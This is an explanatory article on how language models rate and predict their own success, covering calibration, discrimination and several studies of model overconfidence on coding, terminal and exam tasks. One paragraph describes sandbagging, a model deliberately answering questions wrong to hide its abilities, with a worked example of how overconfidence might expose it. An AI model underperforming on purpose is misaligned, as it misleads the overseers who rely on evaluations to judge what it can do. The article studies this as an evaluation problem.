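# How AI systems rate their own abilities without a comparison group, and how such ratings can be corrected

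## What a self-assessment claims and what a comparison group adds

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. A self-assessment is a model's reply to a question about itself, such as whether it can fix a given bug, how good it is at chemistry, or whether it beats some other model. Developers use self-assessments to decide which tasks to give a model, when to pass a question to a human, and how far to trust an answer that nobody has time to check. They matter even more for agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps and run programs as they go, because an agent's failed attempt can cost money or do damage.

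A self-assessment can be wrong, like any other output. How to check it depends on exactly what it claims, which everyday questions such as "how good are you at this?" leave unclear.

### Estimates, placements and ratings

Before a test of 100 chemistry questions, a model might predict that it will get 70% of them right. This is a self-estimate, which is a probability of success on one task or an expected share of successes over many. The model might also rank itself above most other models in chemistry, which is a self-placement. Or it might give itself 7 out of 10 for chemistry, which is a self-rating, a score on a scale with no fixed unit.

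The self-estimate can be checked without any other model, by testing the model and comparing its actual success rate with the estimate. This requires a fair number of tasks, since a single task gives almost no evidence. Even on ten unrelated tasks, a model with a true success rate of 70% will get between five and nine right in about 92% of runs, so a score of five is only weak evidence against an estimate of 70%.

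The same 100 marked answers can't establish whether the model has placed itself correctly relative to others. A model that scores 70 ranks first if the others score 50 and last if they score 90. Checking its claim requires a reference population of other systems or people with measured results on the same questions. That population also has to match the one in the claim. "Most models" could mean this month's best commercial systems or every model ever released, and the claim can be true of one group and false of the other.

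It is unclear what would make a self-rating of "7 out of 10" false. A test score of 70% does not confirm it, because the question did not define a point as a tenth of a test. A reference population can give the number some meaning if other models' ratings and results show how models that rate themselves 7 usually perform. Fixed anchors, which are descriptions or sample tasks tied to particular points on the scale, can also give it meaning. For example, a 7 could be defined as solving undergraduate exam problems unaided.

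### Overestimation, overplacement, overprecision

The standard vocabulary for errors of this kind comes from research on people. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy complained that psychologists were using "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three of ten quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others. Overprecision is too much certainty that your belief is accurate, whether the belief is too high or too low.

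Overplacement needs some care, because some people really are better than others and there is no mistake in knowing it. Moore and Healy therefore subtract the true difference:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other) − (actual own score − actual score of the other)

Someone who expects to beat another person by three points but wins by one has overplaced herself by two. Calculating this requires the other person's actual score, so nobody can do it without a comparison group.

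A student who is convinced she failed a test, but in fact passed, combines overprecision with underestimation. The usual experiments can't separate overprecision from overestimation because they ask "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" one question at a time, and being too sure of an answer is then the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, 2026) used such questions on 11 language models and acknowledges this limitation. It suggests asking for an expected score on a whole test, and then for the certainty of that expectation.

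Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, before learning the result, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes (mean score 8.86), they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but overplaced themselves, meaning they rated themselves too highly relative to others, by 0.48. On the hard quizzes (mean score 0.71), they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. Across the 18 quizzes, the two errors had a correlation of −0.64. Overprecision, or excessive certainty in one's estimates, did not reverse in this way. Ranges that participants held with 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

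So correcting every self-assessment downward would be a mistake, because on hard tasks it would make the average self-estimate more accurate but the average self-placement less accurate.

The proposed explanation needs no vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and the performance of others even less, and they fill the gap with what they expected beforehand. In the model, a score is the sum of how easy the quiz is for everybody and how good or lucky this person is. Someone who scored x, and who expected an average of m, should guess that the average is

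β·m + (1 − β)·x, with β = v_L / (v_S + v_L),

where v_S is the variance she expects in the easiness of quizzes and v_L the variance she expects between people. Suppose she expected 5, thinks both variances equal (so β is one half), and scored 9. Her best guess for someone else is 7, and she places herself two points ahead. If the quiz was simply easy and everyone scored 9, she has overplaced herself by two points although she knew her own score exactly. If everyone scored 1, the same reasoning puts her two points behind. Better knowledge of oneself does not cure this, but results from other people do.

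Language models may not err for the same reason. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the concepts of overestimation and overplacement to three models. They tested placement by asking each model to estimate its success while playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Stated confidence changed with the role, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a persona changes the confidence a model states, but it is a weak test of placement because the same model plays the "other" and the comparison includes no independently measured population.

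### A missing comparison group and a missing answer key

Someone checking a self-assessment may lack results from comparable systems, or a way to tell which answers are right. People confuse these two problems, but they require different remedies.

If a new model is well ahead of all others, its self-estimates on a test with known answers are still as easy to check as any other model's. Older results confirm that it leads, but they include no system near its level, so they cannot show whether its "9 out of 10" means what a 9 from an equally able model would mean. A correction rule learned from weaker models has to extrapolate beyond its data.

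A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. It has an answer key and plenty of models to compare, but their scores are too close together for the comparison to be useful. If three models score 98%, 99% and 99%, a few faulty questions could reverse their order. A model that predicts 99% for itself will be right, but we learn little about its ability from that.

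Some tasks cannot be graded yet, such as a research plan whose merits will show in ten years. Researchers can compare answers from any number of comparable models, but they have no outcome against which to check the claim "I am 70% sure that this plan is sound". More models do not by themselves supply the right answer, just as an answer key for the chemistry test does not show how a score of 70 compares with other scores.

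### Why a bare rating leaves ability open

Suppose that a model's self-rating depends on its ability in the simplest possible way:

rating = a + b × ability

Suppose a model's self-rating is a + b × ability, where a is its general generosity and b is how strongly its rating responds to real differences in ability. A model with a = 5, b = 0.4 and an ability of 5 rates itself 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7. A model with a = 1, b = 1 and an ability of 6 also rates itself 7, since 1 + 1 × 6 = 7. Ability is statistically unidentified here because a single rating can't determine three unknowns (a, b and ability), and asking the same question again only yields the same 7.

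Two anchor tasks of known difficulty would determine a and b. Suppose one task needs an ability of 2 and the other an ability of 8. For each task, each model uses its own scale to rate a system that can just manage it. The flat-scaled model gives ratings of 5.8 and 8.2. Its ratings rise by 2.4 over six units of ability, so b = 0.4 and a = 5, and its self-rating of 7 corresponds to an ability of (7 − 5) / 0.4 = 5. The other model gives ratings of 3 and 9, so b = 1 and a = 1, and its self-rating of 7 corresponds to an ability of 6.

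Three things can go wrong with this result. First, a small b magnifies noise. If a model with b = 0.4 is off by half a point in its self-rating, the inferred ability is off by 1.25. Second, a model may rate itself more generously than it rates others. If its self-rating includes a bonus c that its ratings of the anchors lack, the anchors still yield a and b, but c can't be separated from ability. Third, the method requires knowing how difficult the anchors are. That knowledge usually comes from other solvers' results, so the method indirectly relies on a reference population.

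LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues built, is one exception. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, including the best possible one, so the difficulty of each question is known before any model attempts it, which is possible for very few subjects.

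The linear formula may itself overstate how consistent self-ratings are. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. They were low partly because 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, but the models also chose to pass in about a quarter of those cases. Changing a, or changing b to another positive value, would not alter the order of a single model's ratings, so better values of a and b would probably not have improved these correlations. At a minimum, anchors have to use the same wording and scale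 as the self-rating.

### Calibration and discrimination

Self-estimates avoid the problem of units, because a probability already has a meaning in terms of outcomes. They can still be good in calibration and useless in discrimination, or the reverse. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its observed success rates, so that it solves 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to the tasks it will solve than to the tasks it will fail. Here are two sets of estimates for the same ten tasks.

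| Task | Outcome | Flat estimate | Varied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | success | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | success | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | success | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | success | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | success | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 7 | success | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | failure | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 9 | failure | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | failure | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The flat estimates are perfectly calibrated, since the predicted success rate is 0.7 and seven of the ten tasks are solved, but they don't help in choosing which tasks to hand over. The varied estimates also average 0.7 and are equally well calibrated, since all five tasks rated 1.0 succeed and so do two of the five rated 0.4. They also show which five tasks are safe to hand over.

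AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a success and a failure. With the flat estimates, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. With the varied estimates, 15 pairs are in the right order and 6 are ties, so AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86.

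The Brier score mixes both qualities. It is the average squared distance between estimate and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. The flat column scores 0.21 and the varied column 0.12. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the flat column beats that baseline merely by getting the average right. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

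Reliability is the calibration error, which is zero in both columns. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both. Resolution measures how far the success rate of each group of estimates lies from the overall rate. It is 0 for the flat column and 0.09 for the varied one, which accounts for the whole difference between them.

The pattern in the flat column also occurs in real models. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, after a calibration step. They used expected calibration error, a common measure that sorts estimates into bins and averages the gap between estimate and success rate. Stated confidence had the smaller error (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed close to the overall success rate. But it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier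 score (0.171 against 0.147), so anyone who looked only at the calibration error would have picked the less useful signal. The models came from a single family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to larger systems.

AUROC has the opposite limitation. Halving every estimate in the table would make the estimates far too low but leave AUROC unchanged. A rule that shifts or stretches all estimates while keeping their order, including one fitted on the results of other models, can therefore fix calibration but cannot change AUROC.

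Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a question today and miss it tomorrow. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two outcomes, the correctness of one response and the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of correct answers over very many tries. If a model solves a question in seven tries out of ten, an estimate of 0.7 matches its expected accuracy exactly, but the estimate's average Brier score against single responses is still 0.21. In general, the average score against single responses exceeds the score against expected accuracy by the variance of correctness, which no estimate made before the response can remove. A claim about what a model *can* do should be tested over repeated tries, and Yang and colleagues use 100 per question.

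### Four ways to obtain an estimate

Researchers also distinguish in-advance estimates, which a model gives before attempting a task, from after-the-fact estimates, which it gives once it has produced an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) mainly collected in-advance estimates and found every model they tested overconfident. A model that reasons at length before replying can solve a short task before it states its estimate, so they switched reasoning off for such tasks.

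The oldest of the four methods uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter from A to D, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the estimate. Much of the later work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then used the probability it assigned to that answer being true, which they named P(True). The method suits newer models less well. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of the letter C mostly reflects that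 sentence.

Asking for a stated number is simpler and works on any model, including those whose developers reveal only the text. The quality of these numbers varies a great deal. On a set of hard factual questions, Yang and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.47 for the numbers Qwen3-8B stated in advance, which is worse than the 0.31 that random numbers would have scored. On the same questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.19, better than the 0.30 for random numbers.

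Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The model answers the same question ten times, and if seven answers agree, the estimated probability that the answer is correct is 0.7. This measure, called output consistency, had the best Brier score in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, but it took about ten times as much computation. It also assumes that consistent answers are correct, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets an estimate of 1.

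Finally, a probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the question, and predicts from them whether the model will succeed. Yang and colleagues found that a probe takes less compute than generating one token, and for two of their three models it generally had the lowest Brier scores. But it requires access to the model's internals and a training set of questions with known answers, so it doesn't remove the need for an answer key. Calling its output a self-assessment is also a stretch, because the model itself doesn't state a rating. Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict whether they know an answer, conceded in a footnote that such a predictor might instead learn how hard a question is in general. Results from Ghosh and colleagues, who trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree,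 support this concern. In 9 of 11 cases with factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where probing worked.

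## How well models predict their own success

Barkan and colleagues tested how well models estimate their own success on programming tasks in three experiments. In the first, models gave one estimate before each task. In the second, they decided which jobs to take, and a failed job cost them simulated money. In the third, they worked through long tasks and gave a new estimate after every step.

### One estimate before each task

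The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with automatic tests. The model read a task and replied with only a percentage, its estimate of its chance of solving it in a single attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. The model then attempted the task in a separate run. Overconfidence here means overestimation, measured as the average estimate minus the share of tasks solved.

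The researchers compared models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They ranked the models in each family by general capability, using the average score on four benchmarks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank with each step up in capability among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Most models were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete successfully. Claude was again the only family in which more capable models did this better, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

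The lack of a trend in two families is a little surprising, because a review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), reports that a model's scale and architecture can affect how well its confidence reflects its accuracy. But much of the earlier research asked models about answers they had already given. Predicting whether an attempt will work is a different problem, and models may improve at one without improving at the other.

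### What overconfidence costs

In the second experiment, the model plays a software contractor who receives nine offers in a row. Each offer is a BigCodeBench task that pays $1 if the code passes all the tests and costs $1 if it doesn't. The model states its chance of success and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and sees the result. All earlier offers, decisions and results stay in the prompt, so the model can learn from them without retraining.

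Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half of the offers were solvable. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined every offer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, worked on a slightly adjusted set of tasks.

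If p is the probability of success, a contract is worth on average

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1).

If a model states a 70% chance of success, its expected earnings are therefore $0.40 per contract, or $3.60 from nine. If it solves only half of them, it earns nothing. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn $0.50 per offer, or $4.50 from nine.

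A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. If it accepts a share h of the solvable tasks and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is (h − f)/2 dollars. Suppose it gives solvable tasks somewhat higher estimates, but all its estimates are high enough for it to accept every task. Then h and f are both 1, and the profit is zero. If it lowers all its estimates by the same amount, it might accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of $0.20 per offer. Its AUROC stays the same because the order of its estimates hasn't changed.

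By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts and roughly broke even. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. In several smaller models, AUROC fell with experience. No model lowered its average estimate of success to the true rate of 50%.

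The models were told in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more careful next time. Models that still did not adjust therefore had both the evidence and an explanation of what it meant.

Predicting success was probably easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the test used only the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that all had failed, leaving out the 676 with mixed results. A model could therefore have predicted its own results from how hard the tasks are for language models in general, without any information about its own particular strengths.

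### Do models act on their estimates?

The models' poor results in the contract experiment came mostly from bad estimates of their chances of success, rather than from ignoring good estimates. Barkan and colleagues looked for the stated chance of success that best separated the offers a model accepted from those it declined, given its profit so far. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of this cut-off, so the models acted consistently with their estimates.

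A contractor who cares only about average profit would accept any offer with a chance above 50%. The models had higher cut-offs, which means they were risk-averse. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far is undecided at exactly 70%. If u is the value it places on each level of profit, then

0.7 × u(1) + 0.3 × u(−1) = u(0).

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −2.33, so the model treats losing a dollar as 2.33 times as bad as winning one is good. This caution partly offset the effects of the models' optimism. It also explains why a modest fall in the estimates could cause a large fall in acceptance. The caution raises the break-even estimate from 50% to about 70%, and an optimistic model has more estimates near 70% than near 50%.

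Barkan and colleagues see this consistency as support for the view that models report their confidence reliably. It does not prove that view, because the models wrote the estimate and the decision in a single line, with the estimate first. A model that merely chose a decision to fit the number it had just written would look equally consistent.

### Estimates during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Agents work through tool calls, each of which runs a command or a piece of code. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. It estimated its chance of eventual success after every call and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The researchers tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 of the tasks.

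Most agents' estimates of their own success did not improve as they got to know a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose, then fell below its starting level. Early on, they quickly raised their estimates for tasks they would solve, which widened the gap between successes and failures. But they also kept slowly raising their estimates for tasks they would fail, and the gap closed again. In several of them, discrimination recovered when they reviewed the submitted solution. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they went along. Only four of the ten models had a final AUROC significantly higher than their first: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning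 switched off.

In the third experiment, four models were allowed to reason at length, and they did no better than the others in either overconfidence or discrimination. The first two experiments had switched off reasoning in every model that had it, and this result suggests that doing so did not handicap the best models.

For someone paying for an agent's time, an estimate of success that rises during a failing attempt is worse than a constant error, because it removes the signal to stop when stopping would save the most money.

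Overconfidence could make one kind of deception easier to detect. A model might deliberately score low on a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model believes it can solve 80% of the questions and wants to score 40%, so it answers a random half of them wrong. If it can really solve only 60%, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their target scores by enough to notice, though they did not test this.

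### Newer models on terminal tasks

The newest models in those experiments date from 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is a more recent study of agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The tasks include configuring systems, repairing code and processing data. The study compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model read only the task description before it gave an estimate.

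The two benchmarks were TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. The last column of this table is the sum of the two figures before it, which approximates the average estimate.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 86% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 77% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 80% |
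| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 15 | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 24 | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 41 | 63% |

GLM-5.2 is the least overconfident on both benchmarks, mostly because it solves more tasks, so this doesn't show that it judges its own ability much better. On TBLite, the models' average estimates differ by at most 9 points, while their success rates differ by up to 31. If all three models had always estimated their chance of success at 80%, their overconfidence would have been 7, 25 and 38 points, close to what the researchers measured.

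Success rates were 10 to 24 points lower on the harder benchmark than on the easier one. The models' estimates fell almost as much, so overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. These models seem to estimate fairly well how much harder one set of tasks is than another, even though their estimates of how many tasks they can solve in either set are poor.

The Brier scores are also weak. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. Always estimating 50% would score 0.25. Even GLM-5.2 would have done at least as well by estimating 73% for every task, which would score no worse than 0.20, but choosing that number would require a record of its past results.

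A model's estimate of its own success can be informative on one task and misleading on another. On a task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

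### How people compare

People are also bad at predicting their own success, so language models' failures should be compared with people's. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini (earlier called Bard) and, in the later studies, two Claude models. Their five studies covered football results, the Academy Awards, recognising drawings, and factual questions.

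In the first study, 502 people and two chatbots predicted the winners of American football games over ten weeks, then estimated how many of that week's predictions would be right. People got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%. Bard got 56.7% right and expected 65.7%, but this overconfidence was only marginally significant with ten weeks of data.

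Averages like these can hide large individual errors in opposite directions, so Cash and colleagues also measured how far each estimate was from that week's result, ignoring the direction. The average miss was 15.7 points for people, 11.2 for Bard and 9.4 for ChatGPT. With 14 games in a week and a true 66% chance of success in each, luck would make even a perfect estimate miss by about 10 points on average, so ChatGPT's average miss was about as low as could be expected.

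ChatGPT's weekly estimates had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. It estimated roughly two-thirds every week, which happened to be right, so the match doesn't show particular insight into its own forecasts.

In the drawings study, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches and identified 0.93 on average, according to Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Afterwards, Gemini estimated that it had identified 14.40, so its overestimate grew from 9.1 sketches to 13.5. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did.

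People tended to revise their estimates in the right direction afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 correct answers, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The chatbots did not make this correction and, if anything, became more overconfident. Barkan and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues found the same increase in many models. It also resembles what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models during long tasks, although GPT-4o became less overconfident during those tasks.

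One explanation is that people notice how the work went. Someone who struggled to recognise the drawings can remember struggling and use that to estimate their score. Cash and colleagues distinguish such cues from knowledge about the task, for example that some kinds of words are hard to memorise. Chatbots can pick up this knowledge from their training text, but the researchers presume that chatbots lack anything like a feeling of difficulty. This explanation fits the drawings result but remains a hypothesis, because the studies measured estimates and scores without isolating the cues behind the estimates.

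According to Barkan and colleagues' summary of the results, the models matched or outperformed people at discrimination, meaning how well they separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People were better at correcting the overall level of their estimates after the task.

### Confidence in finished answers

A model should be better at estimating its success after answering than before, because it can inspect its actual answer instead of imagining one. Results from an exam with an answer key show that models may make little use of this advantage. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* tested several models on 237 questions and counted confidence scores of 8 or more as high.

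GPT-4o had high confidence in 165 of its 166 correct answers and in 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro had high confidence in 30 of 32 wrong answers, and DeepSeek V3 in 33 of 35. Predicting correctness only from whether confidence was high would give an AUROC of about 0.52 or 0.53. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant but too small to be very useful. A nurse who checked only GPT-4o's low-confidence answers would have caught four of its 71 errors.

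In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied after-the-fact confidence in 13 models on four benchmarks of mathematics, factual knowledge and common sense. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one, and stated its confidence in the choice. Three other language models then judged the two solutions, and the choice counted as correct if it agreed with the majority.

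Across 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, the model was more confident on average when it was wrong. When Woo and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three judges agreed, the difference was only 0.8 points, and 38% of the choices with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

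These figures for discrimination are discouraging, but the task was unusual. If both solutions are correct, or both are wrong in the same way, neither may be better, and the judges' preference could depend on style. Most of the models agreed with the judges only 50% to 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so there was little for their confidence to track. Most of the models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest with a published size had 32 billion.

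The same data show how an average calibration error can mislead. By that measure, the best of the six models in one comparison was JiuZhang3.0-7B, a small mathematics model, with an error of 0.199. Its estimates fell into two groups:

| Stated confidence | Share of choices | Choices that were correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 53.9% | 49.4% | 0.6 |
| about 98.5% | 44.3% | 58.3% | 40.2 |

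In the first group, the model was almost perfectly calibrated because it assigned 50% to choices that were close to coin tosses. In the second group, where it was confident, it was overconfident by 40 points. The weighted average of the two gaps is about 18 points, which understates the error for anyone who acts only on the confident choices.

These two groups imply an AUROC of about 0.54, so the model did discriminate slightly. They also imply a Brier score of about 0.31 for individual choices, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Woo and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.049 for this model, the best of the six. That score presumably comes from averages over groups of questions. It can't be for individual choices, because the estimates near 50% alone would contribute 0.13.

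Their remedy is to test each subject area separately. A subject counts in a model's favour only if the model chooses well enough there and its average confidence is close enough to its success rate. They repeat the count over many thresholds. On the strictest version of this test, JiuZhang3.0-7B scored 0.019 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.209, although Qwen had the worse average calibration error. All the scores were low, so Qwen's lead does not show that it is reliable. But the two measures ranked the models in opposite order, which is a good reason to check calibration where decisions will be made, for instance among answers above a 90% threshold.

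The terminal study contains a more practical test of judging finished work. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each TBLite task and scored them, and Suvarna and colleagues kept the attempt with the highest score. Random picks would have succeeded on 42.0% of the tasks, and perfect picks on 85.0%. The model's own picks succeeded on 54.2%, which is 28% of the possible gain over random picking. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6% when picking from the same attempts, so the records contained evidence of success and failure that Qwen3.5-9B missed. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

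### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Confidence is a weak signal, so asking a model to rate something else might predict its success better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The idea comes from psychology, where people's judgments of their own performance have several components. The prompts did not define the terms, and each rating concerned a single answer rather than the model's general skill.

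The models included GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, as well as open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and the larger DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks ranged from coding and science to translation and moral judgment, and were divided into a standard and a hard set. AUROC suits such self-ratings because it depends only on their order. The researchers reversed the effort scale so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

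A model's confidence was rarely the best predictor of its success. On the standard tasks, the AUROC (multiplied by 100) of each model's best rating was higher than that of its confidence by an average of 10.1 points for the proprietary models and 8.4 for the open ones. On the hard tasks, the differences were 6.7 and 8.9 points. The best rating was usually effort or ability, while the three emotional ratings added little.

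These gains are somewhat overstated because they use whichever of the seven ratings turned out best for each model. Confidence is one of the seven, so the best rating can never do worse than confidence, and finding the best one requires marked answers. Using the effort rating for every model should give a smaller average gain.

Effort was usually the best predictor on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability were more often best on tasks that mainly require recalling a fact. This makes sense, since a model can answer a recall question with little effort and still be wrong. Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks, and easier on objective questions than on subjective ones. The sorting of tasks into these types is somewhat unreliable, because three language models did it by majority vote with only moderate agreement.

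Asking for confidence in a more elaborate way closed some of the gap. On a subset of the tasks, GPT 5.2 mini reached an AUROC of 0.88 when it stated its confidence after breaking the problem into steps, and 0.89 when it listed four possible answers with a confidence for each. A plain ability rating also reached 0.89. For the two open models in this comparison, effort still predicted success much better than confidence did under any of the prompts.

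Combining the ratings helped only when a program learned how to weight them. Their plain average predicted failure worse than confidence alone, by 7 to 12 points of AUROC. On the standard tasks, a trained combination gained 5 points for proprietary models and 11 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 11 and 17 points. But the training requires answers that someone has already marked, so this doesn't solve the problem for tasks without an answer key.

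Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort ratings had the smallest calibration error and were less optimistic than confidence ratings. This is harder to interpret, because effort ratings are not probabilities and had to be converted. Unlike AUROC, the calibration error depends partly on where on the scale a model usually rates its effort. The researchers noticed a similar effect with pleasantness, which had a low calibration error only because its values lay close to the average.

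Effort may work better than confidence because it reflects how demanding the task was for the particular model. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, while their confidence changed less consistently with size. Effort also kept its predictive value after the researchers controlled for question and answer length, and kept most of it after they controlled for outside difficulty ratings. They call this evidence preliminary and leave open whether the models observe anything about their own processing.

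### From better estimates to better decisions

So far, the models rated their effort after answering. To test whether effort ratings also help beforehand, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline to answer hard questions. In some runs the researchers only gave the model this option, and in others they first asked it to consider its confidence, effort, ability or all three. The table gives the percentage of attempted questions that were answered correctly.

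| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

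Claude and DeepSeek gained the most, and the other four gained little from considering effort or all three once they were free to decline. Even in Claude's best result, 58.5% of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

A model can also raise its accuracy by declining nearly every question, so the researchers computed a second score, F1. It is high only if the model declines most of the questions it would get wrong and few of those it would get right. Considering effort instead of confidence raised Claude's F1 from 0.487 to 0.594 but lowered LLaMA's from 0.176 to 0.060.

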